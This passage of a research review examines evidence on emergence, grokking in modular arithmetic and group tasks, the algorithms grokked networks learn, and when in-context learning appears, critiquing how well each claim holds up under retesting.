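| MMLU stays at chance until the loss reaches a threshold | Held | No repeated pretraining runs | Held on three other benchmarks, but not on eight |
| Word in Context requires a very large model | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies |
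| Length generalisation appears suddenly with size | Clusters remain | Reversed for some seeds | Clusters on both tasks, but width has different effects |
| Pythia models learn to repeat a sequence suddenly during training | Held | Timing varies across ten seeds | Held on three similar tasks; smooth on short cellular automata |

The Pythia result comes closest to surviving all three, but it covers elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion weights, and the plots of correct-token probability show single runs. The famous claims about emergence in large models have much less support, because none of these studies repeated full pretraining with several seeds at that scale. There is good evidence that models can stay at chance on some tasks for a long time and then improve quickly, but little that a given ability appears suddenly at a fixed model size, since that size can change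 with the training data, the seed and the length of the answer.

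## Grokking: which tasks show delayed generalisation

In grokking, a network's performance on held-out data improves suddenly, long after the network has fitted its training data. Most of the evidence comes from modular arithmetic. The first paper on the subject tested a family of tasks and showed that the delay depends on the operation and on the amount of training data.

### The first experiments

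In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on some of the entries in operation tables and tested them on the rest. Such a table gives the result of x ∘ y for every pair of inputs, where ∘ is a rule such as addition. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

The experiments covered nine operations modulo 97, from x + y and x/y to polynomials such as x³ + xy² + y. They also covered operations on the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where multiplying two reorderings means doing one after the other. The network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps and used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay. Most settings used three seeds.

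The best-known result is for division. A network trained on half of the 9,312 possible pairs fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and its accuracy on the other half came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues made this case deliberately extreme, turning off weight decay and allowing ten times the usual number of steps to show how late generalisation can begin.

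Every operation the network learned typically showed a delay, but only when the amount of training data was close to the minimum needed to generalise. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose more closely together. For the product of two reorderings, when the training data made up 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Someone who trained on most of the table for the same operation could easily have missed grokking.

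On x³ + xy² + y, the network memorised the training data but never generalised, even with 95% of the table. Power and colleagues had tuned their hyperparameters on addition and the product of reorderings, and the network generalised only when the learning rate was within a tenfold range, so poor tuning might explain some of the failures. But Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, saw the same failure in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without attention, trained on over 90% of the data. That makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for this polynomial.

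No network could generalise on every operation table. As Gromov points out, there are p^(p²) possible tables modulo p, and most are effectively random, so their visible entries contain no information about the hidden ones. Any claim that networks grok operation tables therefore needs to specify which tables.

### How much data each operation needs

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tested many more operations modulo 97. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% to 90% of each operation's table for up to 300,000 steps, with three seeds.

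| Operation | Smallest share of the table that was enough |
|---|---|
| a + b, a − b, ab | 30% |
| aⁿ + bⁿ and (a + b)ⁿ, for n from 2 to 7 | 30% |
| 2a − b, 2a + 3b, 2a − 3b, a² − b | 40% |
| 2a + b, ab + b, ab − b, (a − b)³ | 50% |
| (a − b)⁴ | 70% |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% |
| a³ + ab | 90% |
| a² + ab + b² + a | Not enough at 90% (67% test accuracy) |
| a³ + ab² + b | Not enough at 90% (18% test accuracy) |

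The table shows whether the network eventually generalised, but not how long it took. Small changes to the operation had large effects. When trained on 30% of the data, the network generalised fully on a + b but got only 3.1% of the test examples right on 2a + b.

This is surprising because 2a + b is nearly the same task as a + b. Doubling every number modulo 97 only shuffles the numbers, so 2a + b is a + b with the first input renamed. But how similar two tasks are depends partly on the network. These two are equally hard for a network like Gromov's, which has separate input weights for a and b. The transformer in Furuta and colleagues' experiments uses the same embedding for a number in either position, so it can't rename one input without renaming the other.

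The modulus matters too. When trained on 90% of the data, the transformer generalised on a³ + ab modulo 97 but not modulo 59 or 113. The number of training examples can't explain this, because 59 gives fewer than 97 and 113 gives more. Song and Ye's threshold for model size also disappeared at certain primes. A researcher who tested only 97, the modulus used in most of these experiments, would have missed these differences.

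Furuta and colleagues then mixed several operations in one training set. Training on 30% of the data was enough for addition, subtraction or multiplication alone, but a mixture of the three needed more. Training on a² + b² and (a + b)² as well helped the network generalise on a² + ab + b² with 30% of the data, compared with 80% when it trained on that operation alone. Adding (a + b)³ improved accuracy on a³ + ab, but accuracy levelled off below 100%.

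Furuta and colleagues also took a network that had generalised on one operation, froze part of it and trained the rest on another operation. Embeddings from an addition network helped with 2a + b, and the later layers of a multiplication network helped with ab + b. But for a³ + ab, none of the frozen parts worked at any data fraction. These failures are hard to interpret, because frozen layers from a subtraction network couldn't be reused even for subtraction. A failed transfer may only mean that the frozen and newly trained parts didn't fit together, although the researchers used the same random seed to reduce this problem.

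### A solution can exist without being learned

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives strong evidence that networks in general can represent the harder polynomials, even though trained networks fail to learn them. It describes a network with weights calculated by hand instead of learned. A separate small network computes each term of the polynomial, and another adds the terms. The combined network scored 100% on the full tables, modulo 97 and modulo 23, of three polynomials that ordinary networks do not learn by training. The paper did not test x³ + xy² + y.

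Being able to represent an operation is a weak requirement, since a wide enough network could store all 9,409 entries of a table modulo 97. Generalising is harder because many settings of the weights fit the training half of a table perfectly, and most of them give wrong answers on the other half. A person can calculate the weights by hand from the polynomial, but gradient descent uses only the training examples. Similarly, the tied transformers trained on Markov chains could represent the best predictor, but they usually got stuck before reaching it.

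*Grokking Modular Polynomials* also proposes a rule for which operations networks can learn. Networks should generalise if the operation has the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), which lets them transform each input separately, add the results and transform the sum. To test this, the researchers trained two-layer MLPs on half of each operation's table and compared operations of this form with versions that had one extra term.

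| Operation | Test accuracy, modulo 97 | Test accuracy, modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4x + y²)³ + xy | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ − x² | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y | 72.3% | 2.6% |

In every pair of tasks, adding one term stopped the network from generalising fully, although it still fitted the training data. This is one of the clearest cases in the grokking literature of a small change to a task reversing the result.

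Whether an operation can be written as h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)) is a good guide to whether networks will learn it easily, but they can sometimes learn operations that can't be written this way. Power and colleagues' network, for example, generalised on a rule that gives x/y when y is odd and x − y when y is even.

### Does weight decay cause grokking?

A common explanation for grokking is that memorising the training data requires larger weights than the general solution does. After the network has memorised the data, weight decay shrinks the weights until the general solution replaces memorisation.

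There is good evidence that weight decay affects the speed of grokking. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained four-layer MLPs on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, with three seeds for each strength of weight decay, for up to 400,000 steps.

| Weight decay | Seeds that generalised | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
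| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 (did not fit the training data) | – |

Manir and Rupa conclude that too little weight decay prevents generalisation, but their results support only the weaker claim that it prevents generalisation within their training limit. The delay was roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, so at a weight decay of 0.00001 it would be about two million steps, five times that limit. Networks trained with this value might have generalised if training had continued.

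Other experiments show that weight decay isn't necessary. Power and colleagues' division run didn't use it. Gromov trained a two-layer MLP on 49% of the addition table with ordinary gradient descent and no regularisation (weight decay or any other technique that discourages memorising), and the network still grokked. Its weights began to grow when it started to generalise, the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts. Regularisation and adaptive optimisers generally made grokking happen sooner and with less data.

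Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found a similar jump without a neural network or gradient descent. They used a kernel machine, which predicts an answer from how similar the input is to the training examples. Their algorithm fits the training data exactly, gives more weight to the input features that most affect the predictions, and repeats. On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. The delay is slightly different from the one in neural networks because training accuracy was 100% from the first round, but weight decay can't have caused it.

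Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, give a formula for the delay when weight decay is present:

delay ≈ (c / ηλ) × ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and the two norms measure the size of the weights after the network has memorised its data and after it has generalised. The formula does not give a value for the constant c. In 293 runs, the delay changed with η, λ and the ratio of the norms much as predicted.

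Manir and Rupa's transformers provide a rough independent check of the formula. With the initial size of the weights as ‖θ_mem‖ and c set to 1, the formula gives delays of about 3,200 steps at λ = 1 and 800 at λ = 5. The actual delays were 58,000 and 12,000, with one seed each. The formula gets the effect of weight decay about right, but c would have to be between 15 and 18 to match the actual delays, so anyone using it on a new setup would need to measure c first.

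Truong and colleagues also prove that, in their model of training with weight decay, a delay can occur only if the memorising solution has larger weights than the general one. They report that sparse parity fits this rule, because the weights grew after memorisation and none of the 15 runs showed a delay. But the rule can't apply to all grokking, since Gromov's network grokked without weight decay while its weights were growing.

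### Multiplication as addition in disguise

Manir and Rupa also compared architectures on addition modulo 97. With weight decay tuned separately for each, the MLP generalised sooner than a one-layer transformer. They then repeated the comparison on multiplication, which they call a "qualitatively different algorithmic task".

| | Average delay, MLP | Average delay, transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
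| Addition | 26,800 | 50,800 | 1.90 |
| Multiplication | 24,800 | 35,200 | 1.42 |

The MLP's advantage shrank but kept its direction, so the claim seems to have held on a new task. However, the task was hardly new. Every nonzero number modulo a prime p is a power of a single number, called a primitive root, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is a primitive root:

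| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 6 by 5 modulo 7, we write them as powers of 3 and add their exponents, 3 and 5, to get 8, which is 2 modulo 6. The answer is 3², which is 2 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 30 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo p is the same as adding modulo p − 1, with the numbers renamed.

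Manir and Rupa left out zero, so their multiplication task was addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. Renaming makes no difference to a network that starts with a random embedding for each symbol. The only real difference was the small change in modulus from 97 to 96, although it could matter that 96 isn't prime. Power and colleagues had already pointed out this equivalence in 2022, and found that x − y and x/y needed about the same amount of data.

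The equivalence also helps explain why Furuta and colleagues found, to their surprise, that frozen embeddings from addition didn't work for multiplication but the frozen layers after them did. This makes sense if the numbers have to be ordered differently for the two operations but are then combined in much the same way. Mallinar and colleagues found direct evidence of this in their kernel machines. When they reordered the numbers by exponent, the learned features for multiplication had the same pattern as those for addition.

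Manir and Rupa's comparison is also too noisy to show a difference between the architectures. With five seeds for each, the gap in average delay was only 1.4 standard errors on addition and 1.3 on multiplication, and the fastest run on multiplication was a transformer's. If we pool the seeds from both tasks, the transformer's delay is 1.67 times the MLP's, a gap of about 1.8 standard errors. The MLP may well be faster, but these runs don't establish that, and the apparent narrowing from 1.90 to 1.42 could easily be chance.

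The comparison of activation functions is more convincing. MLPs with GELU generalised 4.3 times sooner than those with the more common ReLU on addition, and 3.8 times sooner on multiplication. But when the networks were narrower and trained with a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay, none of the five GELU networks generalised on addition, while two of the five ReLU networks did. GELU's advantage therefore depended much more on the training setup than on which of the two supposedly different tasks was used.

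### Delayed generalisation in language models

The original definition of grokking doesn't fit language models well. They usually train on most of their text only once, and the text isn't divided into training and test sets for a single task. Researchers who look for grokking in pretraining therefore have to redefine both memorisation and generalisation.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training example as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalisation by fine-tuning each checkpoint to follow instructions and testing it on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and a scientific subject. Groups of examples reached a low loss at different times, and performance on related benchmark questions improved some time after that.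 The delay was longer for groups that the model memorised later.

A low loss is weak evidence of memorisation here because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the model can accurately predict some text it has not yet seen, which is already a kind of generalisation. The sharp rises in benchmark accuracy are also partly a product of the method. The researchers grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise around that time.

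Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay. They designed a closer equivalent of the original split using BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. For each pair of sentences, they identified the phrases that contain the difference, such as "Paula references" and "Paula reference". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. They measured the delay as the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching 80% on unexposed ones.

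The models had 60 million weights and were trained for 2,000 steps, using three seeds. Only six of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs were suitable, mainly because the models learned the others too early or not well enough, or because too few phrases appeared in the training text. Five of the six showed a delay of 100 to 900 steps. The sixth, which tested agreement between determiners and nouns ("this sketch", not "this sketches"), showed no delay with any seed, although a closely related set on the same rule showed a delay of 100 to 500 steps.

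Muckatira and colleagues compared the delays with those from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes, to check that they weren't accidents of how the pairs were divided. Random splits rarely produced delays as long, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the result. The words in the groups could still explain it, because phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model might learn sooner even if it never saw the exact phrase.

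The delays were also much shorter relative to the length of training. For irregular past participles, reaching 80% took roughly twice as many steps on unexposed pairs as on exposed pairs, while in Power and colleagues' division run, generalising took about a thousand times as long as fitting the training data. The language models improved on both groups within the same short stretch of training, with no long period of perfect accuracy on one and chance accuracy on the other. The results are good evidence that models learn familiar phrases before they apply the same rule to new ones, but only weak evidence that pretraining involves grokking in the original sense.

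## Grokking: which algorithm the network learns

A network that has grokked modular addition gets every sum right, but researchers can't tell from its accuracy how it adds. They have to work that out from its weights and internal activity. They have given several accounts, sometimes because they trained different networks and sometimes because they analysed the same networks differently.

### Addition as rotation

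Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. They found that it places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network then adds two numbers in three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
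2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these with two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With k = 1, the cosine and sine for 5 are −0.22 and −0.97, and those for 4 are −0.90 and −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The table shows the score for each answer before and after the network adds the scores from a second frequency.

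| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The correct answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the highest-scoring wrong answer a score of 0.998, so the network needs several. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined in detail used five frequencies.

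Cosines at those five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The results were broadly the same for other primes, network depths and amounts of training data.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers follow its development. It formed gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat, and it made the later sudden jump in test accuracy possible. The test loss fell only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

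### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed the network but kept the task, addition modulo 59. Ordinary attention can help a network multiply the sines and cosines of its two inputs, as the trigonometric identities require. When they fixed the attention to weight all positions equally, the network could only add the embeddings before the feed-forward layer, and it learned a different algorithm.

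They called the rotation algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. For a given sum, all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the "slice" that contains the midpoint. The scores are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are nearly opposite each other, this distance is close to zero, and so are the scores of all the answers. The next table gives the score of the correct answer for four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7.

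| Pair | Clock, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 | Pizza, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 3 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.12 |

The pair 3 and 6 has a weak score at the first frequency but a strong one at the second. The trained fixed-attention network also used several circles. It scored 32.8% with only one circle left in its embeddings and 91.4% with three. For single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

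Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with different widths and different mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm switched sharply from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks needed a higher share to switch. Changing the architecture while keeping the same task was therefore enough to reverse the claim that networks learn the clock algorithm.

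That boundary applies to only some of the networks. Among transformers that reached full accuracy, 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. The other networks arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' algorithms for later work.

The two algorithms are also harder to tell apart in a whole network than on one circle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the outputs of supposed pizza networks are closer to the clock formula because these networks also use a frequency twice as high as each main one, which compensates for the pairs where the pizza factor is small.

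### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

The abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues see behind both clocks and pizzas resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, for example, we can use the factors 7 and 13:

- modulo 7, the numbers are 1 and 2, so the sum is 3
- modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, so the sum is 10

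The answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

A neuron that follows a cosine can sort numbers into approximate groups even when the modulus is prime and has no smaller factors to define exact ones. Modulo 66, a cosine of frequency 11 completes one full turn every 6 steps, so the neuron has the same value for 0, 6, 12 and so on, and its value depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, 6 steps make 66/67 of a turn. The neuron's value for 6 is then 0.996 of its value for 0, so it responds almost identically to the two numbers. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the network combines several frequencies to find the one answer that fits them all.

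This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. They prove that if a network draws m frequencies at random, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead of 0.1m, four frequencies are enough for n = 113 and six for n = 1,130. In trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. Modulo 66, the networks also preferred frequencies that give exact remainders.

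One exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns about n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number so much. The exception shows that the account could have failed for the other networks too, which makes its success there more informative.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same group, disputes the lower-level difference too. The group downloaded a clock and a pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same disc, which is what vector addition would produce. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, except for MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side. The group concluded that the clock circuit doesn't occur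 naturally in practice. However, Zhong and colleagues had measured the final scores, which depended strongly on a − b in their pizza model but much less in their clock model. A shared disc in the first layer doesn't by itself explain that difference.

### How a reversal can also be agreement

Whether two networks have learned the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes.

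| Description | Do a clock and a pizza agree? |
|---|---|
| The network outputs a + b modulo p | Yes, and so does every network that solves the task |
| It combines a few approximate cosets | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| It scores answers with a particular formula | No, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| It uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Usually not, and two clocks may differ as well |

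The same experiment can therefore overturn the claim that networks learn the clock formula and support the claim that they combine approximate cosets, without either result being a mistake. But someone whose claim has failed can keep making it vaguer until the claim is only that the network gives correct answers. To prevent this, researchers should choose the level of description before the retest and state what result would count against the claim.

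A poorly chosen measurement can also create an apparent reversal. Furuta and colleagues looked for sparse frequencies in networks trained on modular multiplication and found a different pattern from the one for addition, which suggested a different algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the difference to their use of frequencies that suit addition. The paper orders the numbers as powers of a primitive root instead and again finds only a few frequencies. It finds that the network adds exponents, using the same algorithm as networks trained on addition.

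### Two accounts of the same networks

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements and an inverse that undoes each one. The 120 reorderings of five objects that Power and colleagues used also form a group, called S₅.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and gives each possible answer c the score

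trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The score is highest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock score.

For S₅, the networks often used a representation with 4 × 4 matrices. The trace of each matrix is the number of objects that its reordering leaves in place, minus 1. The score of c is therefore the number of objects that ab and c put in the same position, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4 and a wrong one at most 2, because two different orders of five objects can't agree in exactly four positions.

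Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds each, and reported finding this algorithm in every case. The representations the networks used varied between seeds, even on the same group. They called this weak universality, meaning that the networks shared a general method but not its details.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the same set-up for reorderings of five and six objects and found instead that neurons respond to cosets. A coset is a set of reorderings that share some property, such as putting object 1 in position 5.

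The simplest example uses parity. A reordering is even or odd depending on whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it, and the product of two reorderings is even if their parities match and odd if they differ. A neuron receives +1 from the first input if it is even and −1 if it is odd, while the second input contributes the opposite. The total is 0 when the parities match and +2 or −2 when they differ, so a nonzero total means that the product is odd. The activation function, ReLU, turns negative totals into 0, so this neuron detects only half of the odd products, and another neuron with the signs reversed detects the rest. Other neurons use a similar method to rule out other properties of the product, such as putting object 1 in position 5.

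On this account, the network scores c by counting the cosets that contain both c and ab. If each coset is the set of permutations that put a given object in a given position, the count is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same position, which is the trace plus 1. Both accounts therefore rank the answers identically, so the outputs can't show which is correct.

Stander and colleagues examined the neurons of 128 networks trained to compose permutations of five objects and 100 trained on six. Over 99% of the neurons had activity concentrated on cosets to some degree. Chughtai and colleagues had reported recovering the product matrices from the neurons, but Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for parity, where the matrices are 1 and −1. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that a neuron would give the same output for a total input of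 −2 as for +2. The loss fell, which the coset account predicts and the matrix account doesn't.

### Testing explanations with proofs

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both earlier accounts describe individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. They found that the networks learn small sets of vectors, and that the representation's matrices only rearrange the vectors within each set. For the 4 × 4 matrices of S₅, the smallest set has five evenly spaced vectors, and each reordering of the five objects shuffles the vectors in the same way. A neuron's input weights are the positions of one of these vectors along a fixed direction after each reordering. Reorderings that send the vector to the same place give the same value, so the neuron responds to cosets as well as to a representation.

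This also explains why the networks learned one of the two representations of S₅ that use 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the more common representation and ten for the rarer one. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the more common representation needs 25 neurons and the rarer one 100.

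Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network. Each program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far its output for the correct answer exceeds its outputs for the others. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be correct on that input. Checking all 14,400 input pairs directly would give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful only if it gives a good guarantee with less computation.

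| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy on 100 S₅ networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Sets of vectors (Wu and colleagues) | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | – |

The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks, but 0% for about half of all the networks. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify, such as missing some pairs of vectors. These networks still solved the task, so the unified account fully explains only about half of all the networks.

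A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because the guarantee depends on how someone translates the informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may have been too pessimistic. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew couldn't follow the coset account, and the results went in the same direction. So although the interventions could have produced strong evidence against the account, the results Stander and colleagues got are only weak evidence for it.

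Settling this dispute required tests for which the accounts predict different results. More tasks alone would not have been enough, because both teams had studied the same task with the same architecture. Chughtai and colleagues had already tested seven groups, and applying the same analysis to more groups could have repeated any mistake in it. More groups would, however, help test McCracken and colleagues' conjecture that approximate cosets explain what networks learn on every group. The evidence in their paper comes from modular addition and from Stander and colleagues' reorderings. They describe these as the two extremes of group structure and leave the groups in between to later work.

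## In-context learning: when it appears, how long it lasts and how suddenly it comes

In in-context learning (ICL), a network works out a rule from its prompt, whereas a network that has grokked modular addition stores the rule in its weights. Small experiments have led to three well-known claims about ICL: it appears only if the training data contain enough different tasks, it can fade if training continues, and it arrives suddenly after a long plateau. The first two have held in several task families, though the details vary among them. The length of the plateau depends heavily on whether the network trains on one kind of function or several.

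### Two reference predictors

In a typical experiment, researchers draw a fixed set of functions from a wide distribution. In linear regression, each function is a vector w, and the set might contain 1,000 of them. To make a training sequence, they pick one w from the set and generate pairs of inputs x and outputs y, where y is w·x plus some noise. The network isn't given w and predicts each y from the pairs before it. The inputs and noise are new in every sequence, so the network can't memorise whole sequences, but it can memorise the set of functions.

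The researchers then test the network on new functions from the wide distribution and compare its answers with those of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the hidden function is one of those in the training set. It gives each stored vector a weight that depends on how well the vector fits the examples so far, and then averages the vectors:

weight of w ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of w) / 2σ²)

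Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor assumes only that the function comes from the wide distribution. If the vectors in that distribution follow a standard normal distribution, the best method is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

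Suppose that w is a single number, the training set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. The prompt comes from a new function with slope 0.5 and contains two examples, (1, 0.5) and (2, 1).

| | Estimated slope | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising predictor | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Generalising predictor | 0.48 | 1.43 |
| Correct answer | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The training loss measures accuracy only on the training functions, where the memorising predictor is the best possible. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would therefore memorise those functions, so it is surprising that networks ever learn to generalise.

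### How many tasks a network needs

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training vectors while holding the total number of training sequences fixed. The vectors had eight dimensions and each sequence had 16 pairs. With up to about 64 vectors, an eight-layer transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new vectors. With more vectors, it moved gradually towards ridge regression and eventually matched it.

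To locate a threshold in this gradual change, they gave the network more training sequences for each vector. With a few thousand vectors, the extra sequences moved the network away from ridge regression. Somewhere between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) vectors, the effect reversed, and extra sequences moved the network closer to ridge regression. A researcher who used 4,000 vectors would conclude that more training harms performance on new tasks, and one who used 100,000 would conclude that it helps.

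The threshold also depends on the network. It was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² vectors for a smaller, four-layer transformer. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

Three other groups found thresholds in different task families. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) used functions of the form ax + by modulo p, where the network had to infer a and b from the prompt. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used Markov chains, and the network had to infer each chain's transition probabilities. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) gave a network 100 labeled items, then repeated one without its label. The network could either recall the label from training or find it in the prompt.

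| Task family | Training tasks needed to generalise | What raises the number |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression in 8 dimensions | 16,384 to 32,768 vectors | More dimensions |
| Modular functions, p = 29 | About 256 of the 841 functions | A larger modulus |
| Markov chains with 10 states | About 64 chains | A wider network, or only two states |
| Labelled items | About 10,000 items | Longer prompts, or equal numbers of each label |

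In linear regression, the threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from 2¹⁴ vectors at 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ at 32. This increase is modest compared with that in the number of vectors needed to cover the space, which grows exponentially with the dimension. Raventós and colleagues also lengthened the prompts in proportion to the dimension and adjusted the noise, so these results don't isolate the effect of dimension.

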